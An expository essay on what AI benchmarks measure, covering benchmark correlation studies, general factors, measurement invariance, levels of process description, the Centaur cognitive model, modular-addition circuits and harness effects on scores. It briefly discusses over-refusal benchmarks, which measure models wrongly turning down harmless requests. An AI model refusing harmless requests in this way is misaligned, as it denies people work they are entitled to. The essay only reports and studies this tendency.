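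Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on a large scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They collected the answers of 53 language models to 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, based mainly on what its designers said it measured. The capability concepts were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The safety concepts included bias, privacy and refusal (how reliably a model turns down harmful requests).

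The researchers left out eight benchmarks that ranked the models unreliably. On four of these, the best model scored hardly better than the median one. On the other four, scores depended too much on whether a model gave its answer in the expected form. One of those four, bAbI, had 52 items that asked for a two-step route, such as "west north", while the instructions allowed only a one-word answer. Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong. The answer format was an auxiliary factor here, since a model could know the route and still lose the point by following the instructions.

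Desai and colleagues calculated how closely each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks agreed in ranking the models. Capability benchmarks with the same label generally agreed well, while safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. The average correlation within a concept was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety.

But except for summarization, which stood apart, capability benchmarks with the same label agreed no better on average than those with different labels. Models' ranking on one reasoning benchmark predicted their ranking on a knowledge benchmark about as well as it predicted their ranking on another reasoning benchmark. Like the school's tests, these benchmarks converge but do not discriminate between the abilities they are meant to measure.

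Rankings can hide differences between individual answers, so Desai and colleagues also analysed 37 benchmarks item by item. They used a formula from test theory for the probability that a test-taker gets an item right:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

θ is the test-taker's latent trait, the ability or tendency inferred from the answers, and b is the difficulty of the item. When the two are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted two versions of the formula, one with a single θ per language model for both benchmarks and one with a separate θ for each benchmark. They then tested both versions on the fifth of the answers they had held back.

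They scored the predictions by how often the formula gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, using separate traits instead of one should clearly raise this score. If they measure the same ability, one trait should do about as well as two.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from using two traits |
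|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Giving each benchmark its own trait helped less when one tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge than when both tested reasoning. The answers give no evidence that the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" correspond to two separate abilities.

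The testing conditions may have contributed to this. Desai and colleagues limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), so models could not write out their working. Benchmarks that let models work through a problem might separate reasoning from knowledge better.

Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests, and models that do well on refusal tests tend to do badly on them. A single readiness to refuse could produce this pattern, because it would raise one score and lower the other. The one-trait version of the formula cannot represent an inverse relationship, so this single trait, rather than two distinct ones, could account for some or all of the large gain of 0.062.

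Two benchmarks can also rank models similarly even when a single trait fits their individual answers poorly. Model rankings on CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, correlate at 0.57. Yet the gain from using separate traits for the two is 0.063, about as large as the average for refusal and over-refusal. Desai and colleagues treat neither analysis as decisive for such pairs.

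### Format and mislabelled benchmarks

Desai and colleagues also looked for method effects by testing how well a shared concept and a shared format each predicted agreement between benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The three formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a reference exactly, and free answers judged by another language model. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, judged by a language model or not, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

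These coefficients are weaker evidence of a method effect than they appear. In this group, every benchmark judged by a language model tested refusal, and only one refusal benchmark used another format, so sorting the benchmarks by judge nearly amounts to separating refusal from the two capabilities. The high coefficient for format may largely repeat the finding that capability benchmarks agree with one another whatever their label. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, does support a method effect, because it ranked models more like the other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks.

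The bias benchmarks offer a better comparison because several of them score gender and race separately. If there were a stable trait of gender bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlating 0.72 higher on average than gender scores from different benchmarks. They add that "gender bias" may not be a single coherent thing.

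Some benchmarks seem to be mislabelled. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about ambiguous situations. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons carelessly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

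This is good evidence that a high BBQ accuracy score is a poor measure of bias in general. It is weaker evidence that the score measures reasoning, because other bias benchmarks also correlate poorly with one another, so one of them could easily correlate better with something else. To test this on the causal view, one would have to improve a model's reasoning without changing its biases and see whether the score rose.

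Desai and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Benchmark designers often describe their concepts vaguely, so two reasoning benchmarks may disagree because their designers define reasoning differently, not because either benchmark is faulty. The formula also assumes that each benchmark measures one trait, which is sometimes inappropriate. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, combines five signs that need not correlate, so low agreement among them is not a flaw. The 53 models may also represent only one moment in a fast-changing field, although eight of the nine main results held for both older and newer models when the researchers split the sample at October 2024.

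The analysis also does not remove the effect of a general ability that might raise a model's score on every benchmark. Such an ability could explain why reasoning and knowledge did not separate.

### What a general factor leaves open

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, influences people's results on all kinds of mental tests. Suppose each test score depends on *g* and on factors specific to that test. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings, which are the correlations of each test with *g*. If every loading is 0.8, every pair of tests correlates at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two reasoning tests then correlate no more strongly with each other than either does with a history test, so the tests show convergent validity but not discriminant validity.

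Language models show a similar pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, so a general factor does not fully explain the scores. The highest correlation was between two tasks that both involve recalling the attributes of listed objects.

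Kearns first fitted a standard factor model, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few latent factors plus an error. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. It was related to the size of the models tested, measured by their number of parameters, or adjustable values. Kearns concluded that the factor mostly reflected size. Size would then play the same role as years of attendance in the school where arithmetic and French scores rose together.

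To separate the two, Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several latent capabilities, which then influence the scores. In this model the largest factor accounted for only 41 per cent of the shared variance and the second for 36 per cent. Kearns took this as a sign that the dominant factor had been an illusion.

Kearns's own results do not support this. Besides adding information about size, Kearns had rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between capability and performance. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 per cent, almost the same as in the new model, so it was the rescaling that had broken up the dominant factor, not the information about size.

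The thesis also claims that the new model predicts performance on unseen tasks better than an existing method. The model's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

Model size explains part of the agreement between tasks. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining agreement could come from a general ability, from the amount and quality of training data, or from format, since all 19 tasks were multiple choice. Many models on public leaderboards are also slight variations on others, so the sample is less varied than the number of models suggests. In an earlier study of the same leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac (2024) cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove near-duplicates. By Kearns's account, they still found a general factor that accounted for 65.6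 per cent of the variance in scores, and model size explained only a quarter of the variation in that factor.

Even a well-established general factor would not show that all the tests draw on a shared process. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests can correlate as if they shared a general factor even when no general ability exists. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws equally on 640 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 410 skills, so their correlation will be about 410/640, or 0.64. A general factor with loadings of 0.8 would produce the same correlation.

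A factor analysis summarises how scores vary across test-takers but does not show how any of them reaches an answer. If better training improves a hundred separate procedures in every model at once, the models' scores will rise and fall together as if they depended on one procedure. Kearns makes no causal claim about the capabilities in the thesis and suggests that researchers could test for causes by intervening on the parts of a model's network linked to a capability. The pattern of errors on individual items can also help distinguish processes.

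### Comparing people with models

Suppose a person and a language model both get 60 out of 100 on a reasoning test. To conclude that they reason equally well, we have to assume measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if test-takers with equal ability have an equal chance of getting each item right, whichever group they belong to.

In the formula that Desai and colleagues used, this means that each item has the same difficulty b for people and for models. Suppose a person and a model both have an ability of 1, but an item has a difficulty of 0 for people and 2 for models, perhaps because of an awkward answer format. The person has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly and the model has a 27 per cent chance. Another item might have the reverse difficulties because it appeared in the model's training data. If a test contains equal numbers of both kinds, the person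 and the model have the same expected total, and nobody looking at the totals would notice a problem. If it contains more of one kind, equal ability leads to unequal scores.

Such items are hard to find. To show that an item is unfairly hard for models, a tester must compare people and models of equal ability, usually by matching their scores on other items. Those other items must themselves be invariant, so the tester needs an independent reason to trust at least a few items before checking the rest.

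Bean and colleagues found that 32.4 per cent of the articles they reviewed compared results with a human baseline. Such a comparison shows who scores higher on a benchmark, but treating it as a comparison of ability assumes invariance.

A weaker requirement is that a test's items group together in the same way for people and models. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit a grouping based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from human test results and which distinguishes abilities such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. They assigned the leaderboard's tasks to these abilities based on the task descriptions, but Kearns reports that they could not get an acceptable fit. The version that did fit had a general factor and one other factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

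This result counts against assuming that models have the same structure of abilities as people, but it does not test invariance. No people answered the same tasks, so the result may be due to how the researchers assigned tasks to abilities. The study by Desai and colleagues has a similar limitation. Some of its benchmark items come from examinations for people, including the American law school admission test and medical board examinations. Reasoning and knowledge did not separate among the 53 models, but the study did not check whether they separate among people who answer the same items.

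Kearns gives three reasons why methods that work for human populations may fail for models. Developers may release only models that did well in their own tests, the population of models changes quickly, and model size has a strong effect on performance that has no counterpart in people. Kearns therefore advises against applying whole theories of human abilities to models.

Invariance can fail between two language models as well. Desai and colleagues included one benchmark, WMDP, that uses multiple-choice questions to test for hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions, and the scoring counted every refusal as a wrong answer. Claude could therefore score at most 33.4 per cent however much it knew, while a model with the same knowledge that answered every question could score far higher.

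## When do two processes count as different?

One pupil adds 47 and 38 by carrying the one. A second adds 50 and 38, then subtracts 3. Most people would say they use different methods. A third pupil also carries the one but mutters the digits under her breath. Most people would say she uses the same method as the first pupil, although their brain activity, timing and handwriting all differ.

Whether two systems share a process depends on the grain, which is how finely we describe what each system does. If every physical difference counted, nobody would ever carry out the same process twice. If we describe the work only as turning two numbers into their sum, all three pupils and a pocket calculator do the same thing.

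### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels of description in *Vision* (1982). The computational level describes what function a system computes and why that function suits the task. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. In Marr's example, a cash register adds because addition gives a sensible bill, for instance one that doesn't depend on the order of the goods. The register may represent numbers in decimal or binary, and it may add them with gears or transistors.

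All three pupils match at the computational level. The second differs from the others at the algorithmic level, while the muttering pupil differs from the first only in implementation. But an algorithm can be described in more or less detail. Two pupils who both carry the one may reach 7 + 8 = 15 differently, one from memory and the other by counting on her fingers. These are different algorithms under a detailed description, but under one as general as "replace a hard sum with easier ones", both pupils use the same algorithm as the pupil who starts from 50 + 38.

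In the theory of knowledge, the same difficulty is called the generality problem. It arises for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), consider a man who looks out of his window and comes to believe there is a maple tree outside. The process that produced his belief belongs to several types, including seeing, recognising a tree by its leaves, and forming a belief through a window on a particular day. These types are not equally reliable, so a reliabilist has to say which one determines whether the belief is justified. Conee and Feldman argued that nobody had offered a principled way to choose the type that also gives sensible verdicts.

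This problem also affects claims about capability. The table that lists 6,000 of the 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers is right about 74 per cent of the time if we describe its process as "looking up the sum of two two-digit numbers", but always right if we describe it as "looking up a sum that the table contains".

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), ask which physical differences make two things different realizations of one function. Red and blue corkscrews pull corks in the same way, as do steel and aluminium ones if both are rigid enough. A corkscrew with a single lever lifts the cork differently from one with two geared arms. Polger and Shapiro count a difference only if it lies in the features that enable each thing to perform the function and goes beyond the usual variation among things of one kind.

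This rules out the muttering, provided the pupil would get the same sum in silence. We still have to choose how finely to describe the processes, because someone could describe both mechanical corkscrews as using leverage. Polger and Shapiro make that choice using the classifications of a relevant science, but no such science has settled on a classification for language models.

One reason to distinguish processes more finely is that coarse distinctions hide differences that affect results elsewhere. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an animal sees two red shapes and must choose which pair matches them, two blue shapes or a red and a blue one. Experiments showed that certain animals respond to entropy, a measure of how varied a set of items is, even though success on the test looks like a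 grasp of "same" and "different".

An animal could sort sets of items by judging whether they are all the same or by responding to their entropy. Someone who shows the animal only pairs could treat these two processes as one, since identical items have an entropy of 0 bits and different ones have 1 bit. The distinction matters with sixteen items, where a set with fifteen identical items and one odd one has an entropy of 0.34 bits and a set of sixteen different items has 4 bits. Neither set is all the same, but an animal that responds to entropy should find the first much more like a uniform set.

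### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed comparing computer models with people at the level of their algorithms. A model is weakly equivalent to a person if it computes the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm. A program that adds by carrying and one that looks up every sum could both be weakly equivalent to a pupil who carries, but only the first could be strongly equivalent to her.

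Pylyshyn used a system's functional architecture to define when two algorithms are the same. This architecture is the set of basic operations the system can perform without breaking them into further symbolic steps. Two systems run the same algorithm if they apply the same basic operations to the same representations in the same order. Differences below that level, such as neurons instead of transistors, don't count. If recalling 7 + 8 = 15 is a basic operation for one pupil but another has to count up to 15, the two run different algorithms.

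Pylyshyn allowed solution times as evidence of strong equivalence. A child who adds 9 + 2 by starting at 9 and counting on twice should take about as long on 5 + 2 and longer on 5 + 4. A child who counts from one should take longest on 9 + 2, which has the largest total of the three. Guy Groen and John Parkman found in 1972 that young children's times for small sums rose with the smaller number, as counting on predicts. Only the relative times across problems matter, because a computer could run the child's algorithm a million times faster.

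Intermediate states are another source of evidence. A pupil who adds 47 and 38 by carrying reaches 15 along the way, while one who first rounds 47 up to 50 reaches 88. If a pupil says "eighty-eight" while thinking aloud, that is good evidence that the pupil isn't carrying.

Both kinds of evidence can mislead. Different algorithms can produce the same pattern of times, and people may adjust their times to fit what they believe about the task. For example, people take longer to imagine a spot moving across a map when the distance is longer. Some psychologists inferred that people scan a picture-like image. Pylyshyn replied that people know real objects take longer to travel further and may be simulating that. He argued that a process cannot be part of the functional architecture if it changes with a person's beliefs and goals in this way.

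### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychological experiments. The researchers further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. This training adjusted only a set of added parameters, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of those in the original model.

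Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 56 and 57 per cent. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

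Centaur also did well on some experiments outside its training data. In the "two-step task", people choose a spaceship, which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and then choose an alien there who may give them treasure. Some people repeat a first choice that led to treasure. Others consider the flight probabilities, so if a rare flight led to treasure, they switch to the other ship, which goes to that planet more often. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, its choices showed the same mixture of strategies as people's. It also predicted people's choices in a version with magic carpets instead of spaceships, scoring 0.51 against 0.61 for the psychologists' model (lower is better).

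These results bear mainly on weak equivalence, and even that is in doubt, because predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than producing a whole series. Suppose someone presses the left button 50 times and then the right button 50 times. The rule "they will repeat their last choice" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly. But if the same rule generates a series from its own earlier choices, it never switches buttons.

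Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found this kind of gap between prediction and behaviour in Centaur. One of their tasks offered two options that paid off 80 and 20 per cent of the time, with the odds reversed after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less clearly to the reversal, and in some runs never adapted. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning model, but Namazova and colleagues also used human data from the "horizon task", in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted those choices about as well as a specialised model, but did not show the human pattern when it chose for itself.

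Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on the horizon task and reported that it earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. The two research groups compared different statistics, so both findings may be correct. Two players can earn the same total while making good choices at different points in the game.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed or replaced parts of the prompt on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still predicted people better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks when they removed the instructions or told it always to answer J. When they left only the person's earlier key presses, it did so on two of the four. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and does not understand the instructions.

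The misleading instruction is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The rest of the prompt still showed someone pressing different keys, so a good predictor had reason to doubt that the person was following the instruction. The test with only key presses is stronger evidence because it shows how much a model can predict without knowing the task. However, Centaur did better with the original prompts than in any altered condition, so it used some of the information Liu and Ding removed.

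Other tests differed more from Centaur's training data. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a reposted news article, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Pylyshyn would assign this kind of memory limit to the functional architecture, so the difference is evidence against strong equivalence as well as weak equivalence.

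### Evidence about Centaur's process

Binz and colleagues did not claim strong equivalence, and they left a unified theory of cognition as a next step. But two of their analyses resemble the evidence that Pylyshyn allowed. In one, they used the uncertainty of each of Centaur's predictions to predict how long people took to respond. Timing Centaur itself would have been uninformative, because a standard language model does the same amount of computation for each word whether the choice is hard or easy. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in people's response times, compared with 77 per cent for the psychologists' models.

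In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues object that the uncertainty comes entirely from Centaur's output probabilities. They are right that the uncertainty isn't independent evidence about Centaur's process, since any other model with the same output probabilities would have the same uncertainty, whatever steps it used.

The other analysis compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans. In the two-step task, Centaur's activity predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. In a sentence-reading task, the correlation was only 0.007 higher on average. But one system's internal states can predict another's just because both carry the same information, such as whether the last trial ended in a reward, even if the two systems use that information differently.

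Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easily such similarity arises. They asked language models without Centaur's training to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions during the task, and report that these correlated highly with human scans. But they had given the models an example of such activity levels, so the models may have reproduced a typical profile. This is a good reason to distrust high correlations by themselves, but Binz and colleagues used a different method: they fitted to two blocks of scans and predicted another.

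*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* mainly argues that people commit an "ascription fallacy" when they infer human-like mechanisms from human-like behaviour. Da Pelo and colleagues score Centaur's plausibility as a model of people doing the two-step task. It gets 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance and 0.37 for generality, but only 0.17 for structure, which carries half the total weight. The overall score is 0.42, and it ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 when they varied the weights by 30 per cent.

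Centaur's low score for structure depends on the level of detail at which processes are compared. Da Pelo and colleagues require a model to learn from each reward by changing its parameters, and Centaur's parameters are frozen during the task. But the text Centaur reads grows with every trial, so its internal activity could carry an estimate of each option's value that changes after each reward. Centaur may therefore learn if updating such an estimate counts as learning. Centaur also scores zero for planning, because its design has no explicit mechanism for combining flight probabilities with the value of each planet. The score does not test whether the trained network computes something equivalent internally.

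Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur's predictions with five language models that had no special training but could retrieve information about the task's rewards. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better), although their probabilities had to be estimated from repeated answers. When information about the current trial's reward was withheld, the two models retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, little better than the 0.693 for random guessing. People learn the reward only after choosing, so the good scores seem to have relied on information that no participant had when making the choice. The experiment therefore does little to show that matching Centaur is easy.

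Some critics think Centaur would explain nothing even if its behaviour matched human behaviour perfectly. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Bowers and colleagues, argues that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

Binz and colleagues, who developed Centaur, had not responded to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings when it published its article. Their original article does address the charge about explanation, by arguing that Centaur can help researchers find theories. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated, knowing that some experts were more reliable than others. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. This rule fitted people's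 choices much worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 (lower is better). Binz and colleagues examined the choices that only Centaur had predicted and saw that people sometimes followed a better expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which scored 71.7.

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes later work by Binz and others that repeats this kind of refinement until a simple model approaches Centaur's accuracy. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur in place of participants to develop theories, then tests them on ten experiments with people. These uses answer the complaint that Centaur is useless for explanation, but they don't resolve the doubt about strong equivalence. The weighted average, a short formula, predicts the product choices as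 well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters. The two work so differently that at most one can be strongly equivalent to a person at a fine grain.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers know far more about the processes in some very small networks. A popular test case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on the same task, addition modulo 59, can learn different algorithms.

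Both algorithms start by placing the numbers from 0 to 58 around a circle. The number *a* goes at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 1, consecutive numbers are next to each other. With *k* = 2, the numbers go round the circle twice.

The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, as if turning a clock hand by *a* steps and then by *b* more. To do this it multiplies the coordinates of the two points. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

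clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The cosine is largest when *c* is the correct sum, so the network picks that answer.

The "pizza" algorithm starts from the point halfway between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can work out the sum from the slice in which the midpoint falls. Its scores are approximately

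pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is the same for every *c*, so the correct sum still gets the highest score. But when *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores shrink. If *a* and *b* differ by 29, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 1. At frequency 2 they are almost in the same place, and the factor is 0.999. Networks add the scores from several frequencies, so one frequency can make up for another.

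Zhong and colleagues could push networks towards the clock or the pizza algorithm by changing the networks' design, and some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel. A clock network and a pizza network can give the same answer to every sum, so they are weakly equivalent by Pylyshyn's standard. Whether they are strongly equivalent depends on what we count as a basic operation.

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from 0 to 14 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way. But each frequency narrows the answer to numbers close together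 on its circle, and several frequencies together leave only one. McCracken and colleagues found this approximate version in both kinds of network by examining single neurons, groups of neurons and whole networks.

| Description of what the two networks do | Same process? |
|---|---|
| Add two numbers modulo 59 | Yes |
| Narrow down the answer at several frequencies and combine the results | Yes |
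| Multiply coordinates, or find a midpoint | No |
| Compute with these particular parameter values | No, and two clock networks usually differ too |

Zhong and colleagues' formulas and McCracken and colleagues' common algorithm can both be correct, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Which one to use depends on what we want to predict. The common algorithm predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments confirmed this for the networks it covers. But we need the pizza formula to predict that a pizza network's scores at frequency 1 will be weak for two numbers that differ by 29.

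### Several explanations of one network

Even after researchers choose a grain, more than one algorithm may fit the same network. Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this function checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are. Another checks whether only the first is true and whether only the second is. Both algorithms produce the same answers from different intermediate results.

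Some researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret that circuit. Others start with an algorithm and look for internal activity that matches it. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches, and neither gave a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in different places.

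Many researchers use causal abstraction to match an algorithm to a network. They map parts of the network's internal activity to variables in the algorithm and check that changing one has the same effect as changing the other. Suppose we think a network adds by carrying. We run it on 47 + 38, which has a carry of 1, and record the activity we think represents the carry. We then insert that activity into a run on 42 + 31, which has no carry. If we are right, the network should now answer 83 instead of 73.

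Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this test becomes trivial if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can then be matched with any algorithm. They also showed this in practice with language models that had random parameters. These models could not correctly complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With complicated enough mappings, they still scored 100 per cent on the causal test for an algorithm that can.

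The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about physical objects in 1988. He claimed that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a simple kind of abstract machine), because we can choose which of its physical states stand for which states of the machine. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also behave correctly in states it happens not to enter. That reply works less well against Sutter and colleagues, because copying a network's activity from one run into another already tests what the network would do in a different state.

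The usual remedy is to restrict the mapping, and most researchers allow only linear ones, in which a variable such as the carry corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. This prevents the mapping from performing the computation itself, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, so a network that stores the carry in some other way would wrongly fail. If researchers allow slightly more complicated mappings, they must decide how much complexity to accept for a better match, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do so.

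Researchers can also repeat the analysis on an untrained network of the same design. If the mapping works equally well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard recommend connecting such claims to prediction and generalization. If researchers have to refit a mapping for each new batch of sums, they can learn little from it about how the network will handle the next batch.

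Méloux and colleagues consider accepting any explanation that lets us predict and control the network, rather than requiring a single one. This seems reasonable when the remaining explanations lead to the same predictions about the cases we care about. When their predictions differ, the difference suggests a further test. The choice is difficult when two explanations pass every test we can run but differ on inputs we have not yet tried.

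### Where the system ends

Comparing processes also requires deciding which steps belong to the system. The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. Other software is needed to supply a prompt, turn text into tokens, and choose the next token from the scores to produce an answer in words. Many products add content filters, search tools, or programs that run code the model writes.

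Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the core function and treat everything else as background conditions. They regard this choice as largely conventional. Their rule for making it, the fixed point perspective, is that it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in all evaluations. They add that it seems appropriate to speak of a new model when the surrounding software becomes especially complex, for example by chaining together many calls to the original.

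OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test of this rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each from a different harness, the program that presents the puzzles to a model and passes its moves back. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all providers' models alike. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the text available to a model when it chooses its next move.

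Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, the harness counts as a background condition because it varied. Astra is then one model with two scores, like a vase expert who spots forgeries in good light but misses some in a dim room. On this reading, the lower score understates what Astra can do.

But the rule depends on which evaluations we include. If the foundation had published only the Standard result, and everyone else had used that harness too, the harness would have counted as part of the model, and the score of 62.7 per cent would have belonged to Astra and the harness together. It is odd that a second test could change what the first one measured. The rule can also give different answers to different people. A customer who always uses a model with its maker's context management could count that as part of the model, while the foundation, which tests the model with and without it, could not.

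Moving the system's boundary also changes which steps count as part of its process. Suppose a harness summarises a player's earlier moves and gives the summary to the model. Summarising is one of the steps by which the system solves the puzzle if the harness is part of the system, but the summary is an input if it is not. Two systems could make identical moves, one writing its own notes and the other receiving them from a harness, and whether they share a process would depend on whether we count the harness as part of the second system.

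The best place to draw the boundary of a model depends on the question. To compare Astra with another company's model, we need to test both in the same way, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure. The score of 99.9 per cent is more relevant to what OpenAI's model and software can do together. A harness cannot solve the puzzles without a model, although *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, 2026) credits the harness alone. If the same context management raised a weaker model's score by only two points, much of Astra's 37-point gain would depend on how Astra uses the context it gets.

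## Does having a capability depend on how the output is produced?

A table of 6,000 sums can match an adding program on a test of two-digit addition, but it fails on the other 2,100 pairs of numbers. A table of all 8,100 sums matches the program on every pair. People arguing about whether process matters often fail to distinguish these two cases.

The incomplete table's process matters, even to someone who cares only about outputs, because it determines what happens on the pairs that the test left out. Most disputes about AI systems concern cases like this one. A critic who says a model "only matches patterns" usually expects it to fail on untried problems, and further testing could show whether the critic is right. The philosophical dispute is about systems like the complete table, which never fail at the task but might still lack something.

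### Judging by results

On the simplest view, a system has a capability if it reliably succeeds at the task, whatever its method. Harding and Sharadin suggest that machine-learning practitioners work with a version of this view, in which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt wording. A model that fails with one prompt may therefore still have the capability.

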